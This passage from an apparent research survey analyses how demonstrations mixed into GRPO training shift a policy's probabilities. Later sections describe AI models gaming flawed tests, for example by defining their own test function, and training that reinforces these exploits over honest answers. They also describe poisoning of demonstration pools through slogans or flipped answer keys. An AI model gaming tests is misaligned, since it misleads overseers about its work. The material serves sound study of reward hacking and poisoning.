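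The second term is the effect of squeezing, and its sign depends on whether the policy's most likely answers are good. If the policy gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and a correct one 40% of the time, penalizing a third answer that it never gives makes the wrong answer more likely. In a mixed group, the policy's seven own samples outweigh this effect, because their average push toward the correct answer is more than 40 times as strong as the demonstration's push in the opposite direction. When the policy always solves a prompt, its samples all get the same reward, so they don't offset the demonstration's penalty, which is then at its largest. In that case the penalty mostly narrows the range of correct answers.

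A failing demonstration contributes nothing to the policy gradient if every other answer in its group also fails, because all the advantages are then zero. It also contributes almost nothing if it is weighted by the true importance ratio, or if clipping removes its unlikely tokens.

The damage to unrelated behavior comes through traits that the demonstration happens to have. The earlier formula for unscored traits, $A_D(z_D-z_\pi)/G$, changes sign when $A_D$ is negative, so training pushes the policy away from traits that are more common in the demonstrations than in its own samples. Suppose 90% of failing demonstrations check their arithmetic before answering, but only 10% of the policy's samples do. When all seven of the policy's samples succeed, the average push on checking is −0.26, as strong as the push toward a demonstrated habit on a prompt the policy never solves. Training makes checking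 rarer even if the demonstrations failed over something as trivial as the format of the final line.

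## The mechanisms combined in one worked example

Baselines, importance ratios and clipping interact within the same update. To see how, suppose a policy can answer a prompt in three ways.

| Answer | Description | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The policy's habitual mistake | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | Its own shortcut, which passes the checker | 0.099 | 1 |
| C | The demonstrated method | 0.001 | 1 |

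One in eight training answers is a demonstration, and every demonstration uses C. Each answer is a single token with its own logit. The advantage is the reward minus the mean reward, and the step size is 1. An answer's push is the expected change to its logit in one update.

### The first update

The policy's mean reward is 0.1, and the demonstrations raise the mean of the mixture to 0.2125. The table splits the uncorrected update by where the answers came from.

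| Answer | On-policy training | Mixed: own samples | Mixed: demonstrations | Mixed: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.09 | −0.0788 | −0.0886 | −0.167 |
| B | 0.0891 | 0.0780 | −0.0097 | 0.068 |
| C | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0.0983 | 0.099 |

The demonstrations multiply the push on C by about 110 and reduce the push on B by nearly a quarter. These figures assume a large group. In groups of eight, where each answer's own reward noticeably affects the mean, the mixed pushes are −0.158, 0.058 and 0.099. Dividing by the standard deviation of a large group would rescale all three pushes equally, so it would change the speed of training but not its direction.

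The change in an answer's probability depends on the pushes on the other answers as well as its own, because the probabilities must sum to 1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proves that the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference between their pushes. On-policy, the log of the ratio of C's probability to B's therefore falls at a rate of 0.088 per update. C and B have the same reward, but the policy tries B 99 times as often. With demonstrations, the log ratio rises at a rate of 0.031 per update.

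The demonstrations of C also raise B's probability. They lower the logits of the other answers in proportion to those answers' probabilities, so most of the decrease is in A's logit. After one mixed update, B has risen from 9.9% to 12.2%, compared with 11.6% on-policy. C has grown by 27% in relative terms, compared with 7% on-policy. The 110-fold difference in the push on C produces only about a fourfold difference in its early growth.

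### Adding a correction or a clip

The demonstrator always uses C, so the exact importance ratio is the policy's probability of C, 0.001. Weighting the demonstrations by this ratio shrinks their contribution to C from 0.0983 to 0.0001, and the total push on C returns to about 0.0009. The demonstrations then do little except take up an eighth of the batch. LUFFY's shaping function instead gives them a weight of 0.0098, which brings the push on C to about 0.0018, twice the on-policy value.

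When the ratio's denominator is the policy's own earlier probability, clipping has no effect on the first update, which is the same as the uncorrected update. That update raises the ratio for C, the demonstrated token, to 1.27. This is above the usual limit of 1.2, so clipping removes C from further updates on that batch. More than half of the rise in C's log-probability comes from the fall in A.

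If every batch raised C exactly to the limit, C would need 26 batches to go from 0.001 to 0.1. Raising the limit to 1.28, as *DAPO* (2025) does to let unlikely tokens gain probability faster, reduces this to 19. B has the same limit but starts at a much higher probability. Rising 20% per batch, it would pass 0.9 in 13 batches, and by then C could have reached only about 0.01.

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed limit with a limit on how far the whole distribution may move, and derives each token's limit from it. If the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one may not exceed 0.1, a token with probability 0.001 can rise to about 0.1 in a single batch. This removes the disadvantage for rare tokens, but it also means that such a token in a flawed demonstration can become about a hundred times as likely in one batch.

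### How a working shortcut ends the learning of C

Now suppose training has raised B to 0.899 and lowered A to 0.1, while C is still at 0.001. The policy succeeds 90% of the time, so a successful demonstration has an advantage of only 0.0875. The uncorrected push is 0.011 on C and 0.069 on B.

C is still over-reinforced by the standard used so far, since its on-policy push would be only 0.0001. It nevertheless loses ground to B. The two answers have equal advantages, so C gains on B only if it appears more often in the training mixture:

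$$\tfrac78\,\pi(C)+\tfrac18>\tfrac78\,\pi(B)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \pi(B)-\pi(C)<\tfrac17$$

At the starting probabilities, B leads by 0.098, which is below the threshold of 0.143. Two updates later, the lead is 0.151. C continues to rise because A is falling, peaks at 0.43% after eight updates, and then declines. It is at 0.33% after 14 updates, when A reaches about 10%.

If B did not exist and A started at 99.9%, the same demonstrations would bring C above 50% in 25 updates. The next table compares three ways of training, with and without the shortcut.

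| Training | Updates to bring C to 50%, without B | Probability of C when A falls to 10%, with B |
|---|---|---|
| Own samples only | about 500 | 0.10% |
| Demonstrations with LUFFY's shaping | about 270 | 0.10% |
| Uncorrected demonstrations | 25 | 0.33% |

Shaping nearly halves the time needed when the policy has no other way to succeed, but it makes almost no difference to C when the shortcut is available.

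In this example, the demonstration's advantage fades before the policy has learned the demonstrated method, which favors the shortcut, although Yan and colleagues count this fading as a strength. A developer who monitored only the success rate would see it rise from 10% to 90% and might conclude that the demonstrations had worked.

More demonstrations raise the threshold. If demonstrations make up a share $s$ of the answers, C gains on B while B's lead is below $s/(1-s)$. With two demonstrations in every eight answers, the threshold is one third. With four, it is one, so C gains on B at any probability, although both gains slow almost to zero as A disappears.

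### When C fails

If C earns 0 at the starting probabilities, the mixture's mean reward is about 0.087 and the uncorrected push on C is −0.011, compared with −0.0001 on-policy. C's probability still rises by about 4% in the first update, because A also fails and appears six times as often in the mixture. A's logit therefore falls faster than C's, and some of A's probability goes to C.

The penalty grows as the shortcut becomes more probable. When the probabilities are 0.899 for B, 0.1 for A and 0.001 for C, the push on C is −0.099, nine times as strong as before, and one update cuts C's probability by about a fifth.

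Method C may also be sound even though its demonstrations fail, for example because they exceed the length limit. If the policy's own uses of C receive a reward of 1 and the demonstrations receive 0, the push on C at the starting probabilities is −0.010. With on-policy training it would be +0.0009, so adding the demonstrations makes training lower C's probability instead of raising it.

### Combined effects

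The table covers the main combinations. All rows use the starting probabilities except the second, where B has probability 0.899, and the clipped case, which comes later in the same batch.

| Demonstrations of C | Treatment | Push on C | On-policy push | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | No correction | 0.099 | 0.0009 | Over-reinforced 110-fold |
| Succeed, B at 0.899 | No correction | 0.011 | 0.0001 | Over-reinforced 110-fold, but C loses ground to B |
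| Succeed | Exact importance ratio | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | About the same as on-policy |
| Succeed | LUFFY's shaping | 0.0018 | 0.0009 | Over-reinforced twofold |
| Succeed | Own earlier probability, ratio past 1.2 | about 0 | about 0.001 | Under-reinforced until the next batch |
| Fail, as C always does | No correction | −0.011 | −0.0001 | Penalized 110 times as strongly |
| Fail, as C always does | Denominator of 1 with normal clipping | −0.0001 | −0.0001 | About the same as on-policy |
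| Fail, as C always does | No ratio, baseline 0.1 below the mean | 0.0016 | −0.0001 | Reversed |
| Fail, though C works for the policy | No correction | −0.010 | 0.0009 | Reversed |

Lowering the baseline by 0.1 reverses the penalty on C because the mean reward is only 0.087. The baseline becomes negative, so even an answer with a reward of 0 has a positive advantage. Later in training, when the mean reward is higher, the same shift would only weaken the penalty.

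When successful demonstrations go uncorrected, training under-reinforces B, which none of them uses.

### Feedback over a training run

Each update changes the probabilities that determine the next one, so small differences can compound. Each success on a prompt reduces the demonstration's advantage, whichever method produced the success. A policy that has learned C no longer needs the demonstration, but if it has learned B instead, the demonstration loses its influence while C is still rare. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that in the limiting case, where every answer the policy gives is correct, the expected-reward gradient is zero however the policy divides its probability among the correct answers.

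As B becomes more likely, the policy also samples it more often, which produces more updates in its favor and widens its lead. Lochab and colleagues found that even a toy policy that started with equal probabilities collapsed onto one correct answer, because chance differences in sampling gave some answer an early lead. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same amplification for a model that mixes several fixed policies. Among equally good policies, the ones with more initial weight grow faster.

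Sinha and colleagues call such a collapse inevitable, but it can take a long time. In the mixed run, A eventually declines roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates, and the advantages of B and C shrink with it. Cutting C's remaining probability by a factor of ten takes about 300 times as many updates. Developers usually stop long before that, so C loses probability mainly in the early updates, when A is still common.

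d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this kind of narrowing on tasks with several correct solutions, such as coloring a graph. The checker recorded which solution each answer used. Training a 3-billion-parameter model reduced the diversity of its correct answers in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the Python tasks, the model could initially solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after one of the training methods it could do so for only 22.

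Their remedy stores one correct example of each solution the model finds and trains on the stored examples with a separate imitation loss. With $k$ stored solutions and a loss weight $\lambda$, the push on a stored solution $y$ is

$$\lambda\left(\frac1k-\pi(y)\right)$$

If the store contains B and C, and B's probability has reached 0.899, this adds $0.499\lambda$ to the push on C and subtracts $0.399\lambda$ from the push on B. The formula does not include the policy's success rate, so a working shortcut does not weaken the push on C.

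In one experiment, the chance that two correct answers used different solutions was 0.4% with no stored solutions, 21.8% with one stored per prompt, and 37.2% with all the solutions found. The share of problems solved within eight attempts rose from 44.4% with none stored to 70.7% with one and 79.6% with all. These large gains support keeping the imitation loss outside the group. However, the model generated the stored solutions itself, so the results do not show how well the method works with unfamiliar demonstrations.

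A rare answer can also stay rare because REINFORCE steps scale with an answer's current probability. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) derives this for a model with two rewarded answers. Seven samples from the model include C only 0.7% of the time, and importance ratios and clipping both limit how much the demonstrations can make up for this. Under shaping, nearly all of the 270 updates in the table go to raising C's probability from near zero.

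Fixed samples can help a rare answer gain probability, provided it has a higher reward than competing answers. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy trained on samples from an older copy of itself that is updated only occasionally, using raw positive rewards with no baseline. Between updates, the training target is the old policy's distribution reweighted by reward, so a leading answer stops gaining probability once it reaches its share of that target. On-policy training has no such stopping point and can keep favoring a mediocre answer for a long time.

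With three possible answers and a starting probability of 0.001 for the best one, the bounds scale as a million steps for on-policy training and about 7,000 with a well-chosen refresh interval, ignoring constants. This result would apply to C only if C earned a higher reward than B. If their rewards are equal, reweighting doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities.

### What the one-choice model leaves out

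In this example, the policy uses one token to choose a method. A real demonstration contains thousands of tokens, and the weights depend on how its unlikely steps are distributed. The twofold figure for LUFFY's shaping applies to a demonstration with one surprising step. In the earlier case of ten mildly unfamiliar tokens, it would be 19-fold.

Long answers also share tokens. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a correct answer that ended with "North Queensland Cowboys" and an incorrect one that ended with "North Queensland". The two were otherwise nearly identical, so the penalty on the incorrect answer fell mostly on tokens that the correct answer also contained. In the three-answer model, by contrast, A and C share no tokens, so a penalty on A can only help C.

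Language models also share parameters between answers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) measures the coupling between two answers as the inner product of the gradients of their log-probabilities. If the coupling is positive, reinforcing one answer also makes the other more likely. In the three-answer model, the coupling between B and C starts at 0.72, because raising the probability of either one lowers A's, and falls to −0.08 once B's probability reaches 0.899.

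In a language model, the coupling also depends on what the answers have in common. Huang and colleagues sorted a 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers to competition problems by solution method. Answers that used the same method had much stronger positive coupling than answers that used different methods, which had weak or negative coupling. Demonstrations can therefore strengthen related answers that the policy already gives. If the shortcut shares many steps with the demonstrated method, they may strengthen the shortcut too.

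The simple model also fails to reproduce the early dip in LUFFY's training reward. In the three-answer example, uncorrected demonstrations raise the success rate faster than on-policy training does from the first update, and there is no reason to expect LUFFY's weaker weighting to lower it. A partly learned method can fail where the old method would have succeeded, but the simple model can't represent this because it treats each method as one token.

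Finally, the example has only one prompt. A shortcut that works on one problem may fail on another, where the demonstration would keep its full advantage. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, learning the demonstrated method, C, on the second problem could also raise its probability on the first. How long the model retains C therefore depends on how many training prompts the shortcut can solve.

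## Training with curated demonstration pools

A developer who chooses the demonstrations controls which behaviors training can push on, but not whether it pushes toward or away from them. A demonstration in a group pushes on an unscored trait by an average of $A_D(z_D-z_\pi)/G$. The choice of pool sets $z_D$, the trait's frequency among the demonstrations. The advantage $A_D$, including its sign, depends on the demonstration's reward and on how well the policy's own samples score. A separate imitation loss replaces $A_D$ with a weight that the developer chooses.

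### Filtering for correctness

Most pools contain only answers that passed a checker. This filter is partly redundant when demonstrations are grouped with the model's own samples, because training scores them anyway. In that case, it mainly prevents the side effects of penalizing text that is unfamiliar to the model. The filter matters more with a separate imitation loss, which ignores the score and would train the model to copy wrong answers too.

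*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, published in October 2026, uses a simulation to measure how much wrong demonstrations reduce accuracy. Each synthetic problem is a chain of decisions, and an answer earns a reward only if every decision is valid. Hard problems contain four hard decisions. The policy starts with a 1 in 16 chance of getting each one right, so it gets all four right about once in 65,000 attempts. There are eight kinds of hard decision, and the reference solutions are always wrong on three of them. The table shows accuracy on new hard problems after three passes through the data.

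| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.0% |
| GRPO plus imitation of the references | 12.8% |
| Guided answers, all imitated | 12.8% |
| Guided answers, imitated only if they pass | 99.5% |

The guided answers come from the policy itself after it has seen part of the reference solution. At each revealed step it follows the reference 70% of the time, so it sometimes avoids a wrong step and finds a valid solution. An average of only 7.4 guided answers per run passed the filter, but these were enough because the same decisions recur across problems.

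The simulated checker evaluates every decision, whereas a typical mathematics checker evaluates only the final answer. In one of the paper's examples, a guided answer correctly gives 36 as the smallest perfect square above 1 whose number of factors is also a perfect square, but part of its argument is about perfect numbers, which are irrelevant to the question. The answer passes because 36 is correct, and training teaches the model to imitate the irrelevant part too.

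### How many demonstrations, and when

Each demonstration that replaces one of the policy's own samples makes the group less likely to contain a correct solution written by the policy. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, at least one of its samples is correct in 57% of groups with eight samples, 52% with seven, and 34% with four. A developer can avoid this reduction by keeping all eight samples and adding the demonstration as a ninth answer, as *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) does in its version of LUFFY.

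The share of outside answers can also change during training. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) starts with only outside answers, lowers their share to zero over the first half of training, and then uses only the policy's own samples. Because this schedule depends only on how much of the training run has passed, it can remove outside answers for a problem the policy still cannot solve.

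Another option is to use a demonstration only when the policy fails. The table gives the average weight on a successful demonstration when advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. The last column assumes an imitation loss with a weight of 1.

| Policy's success rate | In every group | In the group only if eight own samples fail | Imitation only if five own samples fail |
|---|---|---|---|
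| 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

With either conditional rule, the policy's own successes keep their full advantages because they never share a group with a demonstration. But the demonstration's influence ends sooner. In the earlier example with a shortcut that succeeds 90% of the time, all eight of the policy's own samples would fail in only about one group in 100 million, so the policy would almost never be trained on the demonstrated method again.

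### SuperRL

In *SuperRL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) adopted the method in the imitation column after two failed attempts to add written solutions to GRPO. They first added each prompt's reference solution to the sampled answers and scored it with the same checker, but validation accuracy fell throughout training. They then had the policy paraphrase each solution and gave the paraphrase the original's reward. The paraphrases often changed the meaning of multi-step solutions, so training rewarded faulty reasoning as if it were correct.

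Liu and colleagues conclude that outside answers violate GRPO's assumption that samples come from the policy. The first failure is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the failed runs, and its formula multiplies the solution's log-probability by its raw reward, with no baseline. If the code matches the formula, a correct solution kept its full weight no matter how well the policy was doing, unlike in Mixed-Policy GRPO. The plain mixture in LUFFY's experiments lost only about one point. Running the checker on the rewritten solution would fix the second failure.

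SuperRL samples five answers per prompt. It applies an ordinary GRPO update if any answer earns a reward, and otherwise trains the model to imitate the reference solution. Liu and colleagues trained separately on five mathematics datasets and tested each resulting model on seven. SuperRL beat plain reinforcement learning in 24 of the 35 comparisons, lost ten and tied one. It beat imitation followed by reinforcement learning in 30 of the 35.

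Five of SuperRL's ten losses to plain reinforcement learning came from training on LIMO, a set of 817 especially hard problems. It also did badly on HiTab, a set of questions about tables, where it scored 18.5%, compared with 30.0% for reinforcement learning alone and 38.6% for imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that a single success turns imitation off too early, before the model has learned how to reason about tables. This fits the steep decline in the table above.

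### Giving part of a solution

Methods that give the policy only part of a solution differ in where they cut the solution and how they phase it out. Prefix-RFT, as *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes it, shortens the opening taken from the demonstration on a fixed schedule. BREAD starts new attempts from intermediate steps of an expert's solution. *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (2026) gives the policy only a description of a strategy, without any solution steps.

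*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* adjusts the length of the hint for each problem. The policy first tries the problem without a hint. If every attempt fails, the next pass through the data adds one segment of the reference solution to the hint. If any attempt succeeds, the next pass removes one. With four attempts, hints tend to shrink once the policy solves the problem more than 16% of the time. Answers generated with the hint never enter the group. The policy is trained to imitate such an answer only if it scores higher than every unguided answer to the same problem, and the hint is removed from the prompt for that training.

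Removing the hint from the prompt before training on guided answers matters. When the simulated policy received GRPO updates on those answers with the hint still in the prompt, it solved 0.4% of hard problems unaided. A policy shown the full reference every time also generalized poorly, even with the hint removed for imitation. It solved 71.2% of the hard training problems but only 1% of new ones, because it had learned to copy the exposed answers.

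*Off-Context GRPO* also trains the model to answer the prompt without the hint, but it uses importance ratios to correct for the guidance, which brings back the tradeoff between tiny weights and bias.

On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization averaged 26.8 on four mathematics benchmarks. HINT, the best earlier method in the comparison, averaged 21.8, followed by CHORD at 21.1, BREAD at 20.6, GRPO at 19.7 and LUFFY at 18.6. Most of the gain over HINT came from two of the benchmarks, and the score on competition problems was only slightly higher, at 5.1 compared with 4.9. The guided prompt shows the policy its previous answer and that answer's score as well as the reference solution, so the reference solution may not account for the whole gain. The comparison leaves out imitation followed by reinforcement learning, which was the stronger baseline in the corrected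 tests by Limozin and colleagues.

The paper also proves that guidance can speed up learning. If the policy's initial success rate is $p_0$, the expected number of visits to a prompt grows like $\log(1/p_0)$ with guidance and at least like $1/p_0$ without it. The proof assumes one correct and one incorrect answer, so it does not show which of several correct methods the policy learns.

### A separate imitation loss

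Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, keep demonstrations out of the groups altogether. Their method, CHORD, minimizes

$$(1-\mu)\,\mathcal L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu\,\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The weight $\mu$ does not depend on a demonstration's score. The demonstrations also do not have to answer the prompts used for reinforcement learning. In the mathematics experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model imitated DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 5,000 problems and trained on 20,000 different problems with reinforcement learning.

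One version, CHORD-μ, lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. Keeping $\mu$ fixed worked less well and sometimes did no better than GRPO alone. The other version, CHORD-φ, holds $\mu$ at 0.1 and multiplies each demonstrated token's loss by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's probability for that token. This gives little weight to tokens with $p$ near 0 or 1.

Several other methods combine imitation with reinforcement learning. HPT uses the same switch as SuperRL, according to Limozin and colleagues. ReLIFT collects hard questions during reinforcement learning and runs an imitation update once it has enough of them, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). SRFT applies both an imitation loss and a reinforcement-learning loss to the demonstrations, with weights that depend on entropy. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable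 Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* reports that SRFT constantly collapsed in tests using public code. *GAC* (2026) adjusts the imitation weight during training according to how noisy the training signals are.

The table shows accuracy on AMC competition problems as reported by Zhang and colleagues in 2025 and by *GAC* in 2026.

| Method | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.1 | 52.1 |
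| LUFFY | 52.8 | 63.1 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | – |
| CHORD | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| HPT | – | 63.4 |
| GAC with token weights | – | 67.2 |

Both papers report the same figures for GRPO and CHORD, but LUFFY gained ten points and went from far behind CHORD to slightly ahead. Zhang and colleagues trained LUFFY on 20,000 problems instead of the original 45,000, which may explain part of the difference. This large a change in LUFFY's score makes the ranking of hybrids uncertain, and *GAC* used only three random seeds. Limozin and colleagues also list CHORD among the methods whose imitation baselines may need checking.

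The evidence is more consistent on how to train on the demonstrations. Limozin and colleagues point out that in HPT's experiments, plain imitation of the demonstrations matched or beat an off-policy reinforcement-learning update on them. When all the demonstrations are correct, the reward adds little information about them, and the group-relative advantage mostly controls how quickly they are phased out.

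### An honest demonstration and a flawed test

A developer may choose demonstrations for a trait that the reward does not measure, such as honesty or caution. By the covariance rule, demonstrations in a group amplify the trait only if answers with it score higher than answers without it, no matter how many demonstrations the developer adds.

A flawed test can make honest answers score worse than exploits. Suppose a model can pass a programming task's test without solving the problem. The demonstration is a partial solution, honestly labeled as partial, and it fails the test. Six of the policy's seven own samples pass by exploiting the test, and the seventh is an honest attempt that also fails. With six successes and two failures in the group, each exploit gets an advantage of 0.58 and each honest answer gets −1.73.

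Without the demonstration, the average push on honesty in the group would be −0.35. Adding the demonstration changes the average to −0.43, so an example meant to teach honesty strengthens the training against honesty. If all seven of the model's own samples exploit the test, the honest demonstration gets a push of −2.65, and the squeezing effect moves most of the probability it loses to the exploit.

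*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two models built on the same base and found much more of this exploitation in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had undergone large-scale reinforcement learning, than in DeepSeek-V3.

Methods that use demonstrations only when the policy fails do not help either. SuperRL and HPT imitate demonstrations only when none of the policy's own samples pass, which seldom happens once the policy has found the exploit. Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization accepts guided answers only if they outscore the unguided ones, and an honest answer that fails never does. A correctness filter would have removed the honest demonstration from the pool before training began.

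### Comparing the remedies

A model with two answers makes it possible to compare the remedies. The exploit always earns 1, the honest answer always earns 0, and $h$ is the probability that the policy answers honestly. Advantages are not divided by the standard deviation unless stated. With a separate imitation loss on honest demonstrations, weighted $\lambda$ relative to the reinforcement-learning loss, the log-odds of honesty change at the rate

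$$2\,(1-h)\,(\lambda-h)$$

Honesty rises while $h$ is below $\lambda$ and falls while it is above, so it settles at $\lambda$. The imitation loss therefore preserves some honesty even when the reward opposes it, but a weight of 0.1 keeps honesty at only 10%. CHORD-μ ends with $\mu=0.05$, which corresponds to $\lambda=0.053$, so honesty would fall to about 5% if training continued long enough.

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation strengthens the push toward the exploit when honest answers are rare. The share of honest answers then settles at $\lambda^2/(1+\lambda^2)$, which is about 1% when $\lambda = 0.1$. CHORD-φ's token weights remove this floor. If honesty depends on one token, the imitation push shrinks with that token's probability, and for any $\lambda$ below 1 it is always weaker than the push toward the exploit.

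| Treatment of the honest demonstration | Advantage or weight in the group above | Long-run share of honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| In the group, joint mean | −0.75 | 0 |
| In the group, mean of own samples | −0.86 | 0 |
| Separate baseline for demonstrations | 0 | 0 |
| In the group, honesty earns a bonus of 0.5 | −0.375 | 0 |
| In the group, honesty earns a bonus of 1.5 | 0.375 | 100% |
| Separate imitation loss, weight 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
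| CHORD-φ | at most 0.03 | 0 |

A separate baseline stops the demonstration from doing harm, but it doesn't change the policy's own samples, which keep reinforcing the exploit.

Scoring the trait is the only remedy in the table that favors honest answers over exploits, and it does so only if the bonus for honesty exceeds the reward for passing the test. In general, the bonus must exceed the difference in average reward between exploits and honest answers. A smaller bonus slows the decline in honest answers if advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. With division, a smaller bonus has no effect in this example because the group still contains only two different rewards. The honest answers get an advantage of −1.73 whether the bonus is 0 or 0.99, and +1.73 once it exceeds 1.

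This threshold makes a trait reward hard to tune. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents to decline questions they could not answer. In training from scratch, a reward of only 0.05 for declining led the model to refuse 99.9% of questions. Dividing by the standard deviation would help explain this, because in a group of failures it gives a refusal with a reward of 0.05 the same advantage as a correct answer with a reward of 1.

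A more precise reward function gives credit for the trait only where it is appropriate. *Abstain-R1* (2026) combines scores for correct answers, accurate abstention, format and the quality of the model's clarifications, so that refusing everything is no longer a good strategy. But the developer then needs a reliable way to judge when abstaining is right, and the policy can learn to exploit that judgment too.

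Training on a trait reward may also make the trait more durable. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), a model rewarded for beneficial traits kept more of its aligned behavior during later harmful fine-tuning than a model without reinforcement learning did. The paper notes that the comparison cannot show whether the trait reward or reinforcement learning in general was responsible.

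A developer can also leave the reward unchanged and try to keep the policy from sampling the exploit. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model trained on coding tasks in which it could define its own test function and pass automatically. With ordinary training, it did so in 49.8% of its answers under the system prompt used in training. Adding a regularizer suppressed the exploit and kept the gain in accuracy. The paper suggests that the regularizer made the model less likely to try the exploit, so reinforcement learning had fewer examples of it to reward. If so, the regularizer works best when it is added before the policy has learned the exploit.

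### Experiments on seeded traits

No published experiment appears to have mixed demonstrations of a chosen trait into GRPO groups and measured how far the trait spread, so the figures for the honest demonstration are derived from the update rule.

The closest measurement is of answer length, a trait that nobody chose and the reward did not measure. DeepSeek-R1's answers are much longer than those of the models Zhang and colleagues trained. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

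| Answers from | Mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (demonstrations) | 6,132 | 315 |
| Model before training | 659 | 147 |
| GRPO | 1,423 | 118 |
| CHORD-μ | 6,081 | 197 |
| CHORD-φ | 2,444 | 120 |

Tool use is the more informative case, because the demonstrations were long but reinforcement learning alone (GRPO) made answers shorter. In mathematics, GRPO also lengthened answers, so part of the increase there may have helped the model solve problems. In tool use, CHORD-μ kept answers much longer than GRPO did, even though the imitation weight had fallen to 0.05, while CHORD-φ produced answers of almost the same length as GRPO. The two-answer model also predicts that a plain imitation loss preserves a trait despite pressure from the reward, and that adding token weights mostly removes this effect.

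Refusal data gave less control. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, imitation alone left refusal rates at around 10–13%. Changing the reinforcement learning data mix produced a 52.2% refusal rate when training from scratch, but when training began with imitation, it produced a model that ignored the fact that some questions had no answer.

The choice of prompts also affects which traits remain after training. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained a model that could reason forward and backward on two kinds of problem, each suited to one style. When 50%, 75% or 90% of the problems favored forward reasoning, about the same share of the model's answers used it after training. The model had learned to choose a style for each problem. By analogy, adding tasks with sound tests may teach a model to be honest on those tasks while it continues to exploit tasks with flawed tests, if it can tell them apart.

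When demonstrations are used also matters. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) used examples to teach small neural networks a rule of conduct, then trained them on a task that rewarded breaking it. Networks that kept training on the examples during the task broke the rule with a probability of at most 0.0001. Networks that didn't ended up always breaking it, across all random seeds. These were not language models, but the result supports keeping an imitation loss active throughout reinforcement learning instead of relying on an earlier imitation stage.

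*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a similar warning for language models. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained models on documents stating that exploiting a reward is compatible with being well aligned, hoping that models that learned to exploit their reward would not become misaligned in other ways. The models appeared to accept the claim but still became significantly more misaligned after learning to exploit the reward.

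## Training with adversarial demonstration pools

The formula for unscored traits, $A_D(z_D-z_\pi)/G$, implies that a hostile contributor to a demonstration pool can spread such a trait by supplying answers that score above the group average and show the trait more often than the policy's own samples do.

A response can score well and still have an unwanted trait because most rewards test only part of it. A mathematics checker, for example, compares the final answer with the known result. If a correct solution opens with an irrelevant slogan, it still passes, and GRPO multiplies the gradients of all its tokens, including those in the slogan, by the same advantage.

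### What ordinary GRPO keeps out

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) call GRPO "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". They are referring to centralized training, where one trusted developer runs the machines, the policy writes every answer, and a fixed rule scores the answers. This setup uses no human preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. They note that their argument does not cover decentralized training, where untrusted participants write some of the answers.

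Using GRPO does not by itself rule out corrupted labels, because a developer can pair it with a reward model fitted to preference labels. A demonstration pool can also introduce corrupted answers, even when training runs on trusted machines. The update treats a poisoned answer the same way whether it came from a hostile participant or a downloaded dataset.

Bias can also enter training through the answer key. *It Takes One to Bias Them All* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) used GRPO on a single biased example. According to PulseAugur's *Single biased example can break LLM alignment, study finds*, the resulting stereotyped reasoning spread to other social attributes and other benchmarks. The bias appears to have come from the reward rather than from a demonstration. The code page of LIT @ UMich, the research group behind the paper, describes the training example as "flipped", and MichiganNLP's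 released dataset has the same word in its name. If the answer key was flipped, the stereotyped option would earn the reward, and GRPO would reinforce biased reasoning that the policy wrote itself.

*One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks* (Deng, Arif and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, shows how much one example can change a model's behavior when the answer key is correct. GRPO on one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on that test from 79.9% to 92.9%. Putting the same example in the prompt, without training, raised accuracy to 99.0%. The model had learned to answer "not enough information" when the question named nobody in particular, which BBQ rewards. The study uses "demonstration" to mean an example in the prompt, and its GRPO groups included no outside answers.

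### Hail to the Thief

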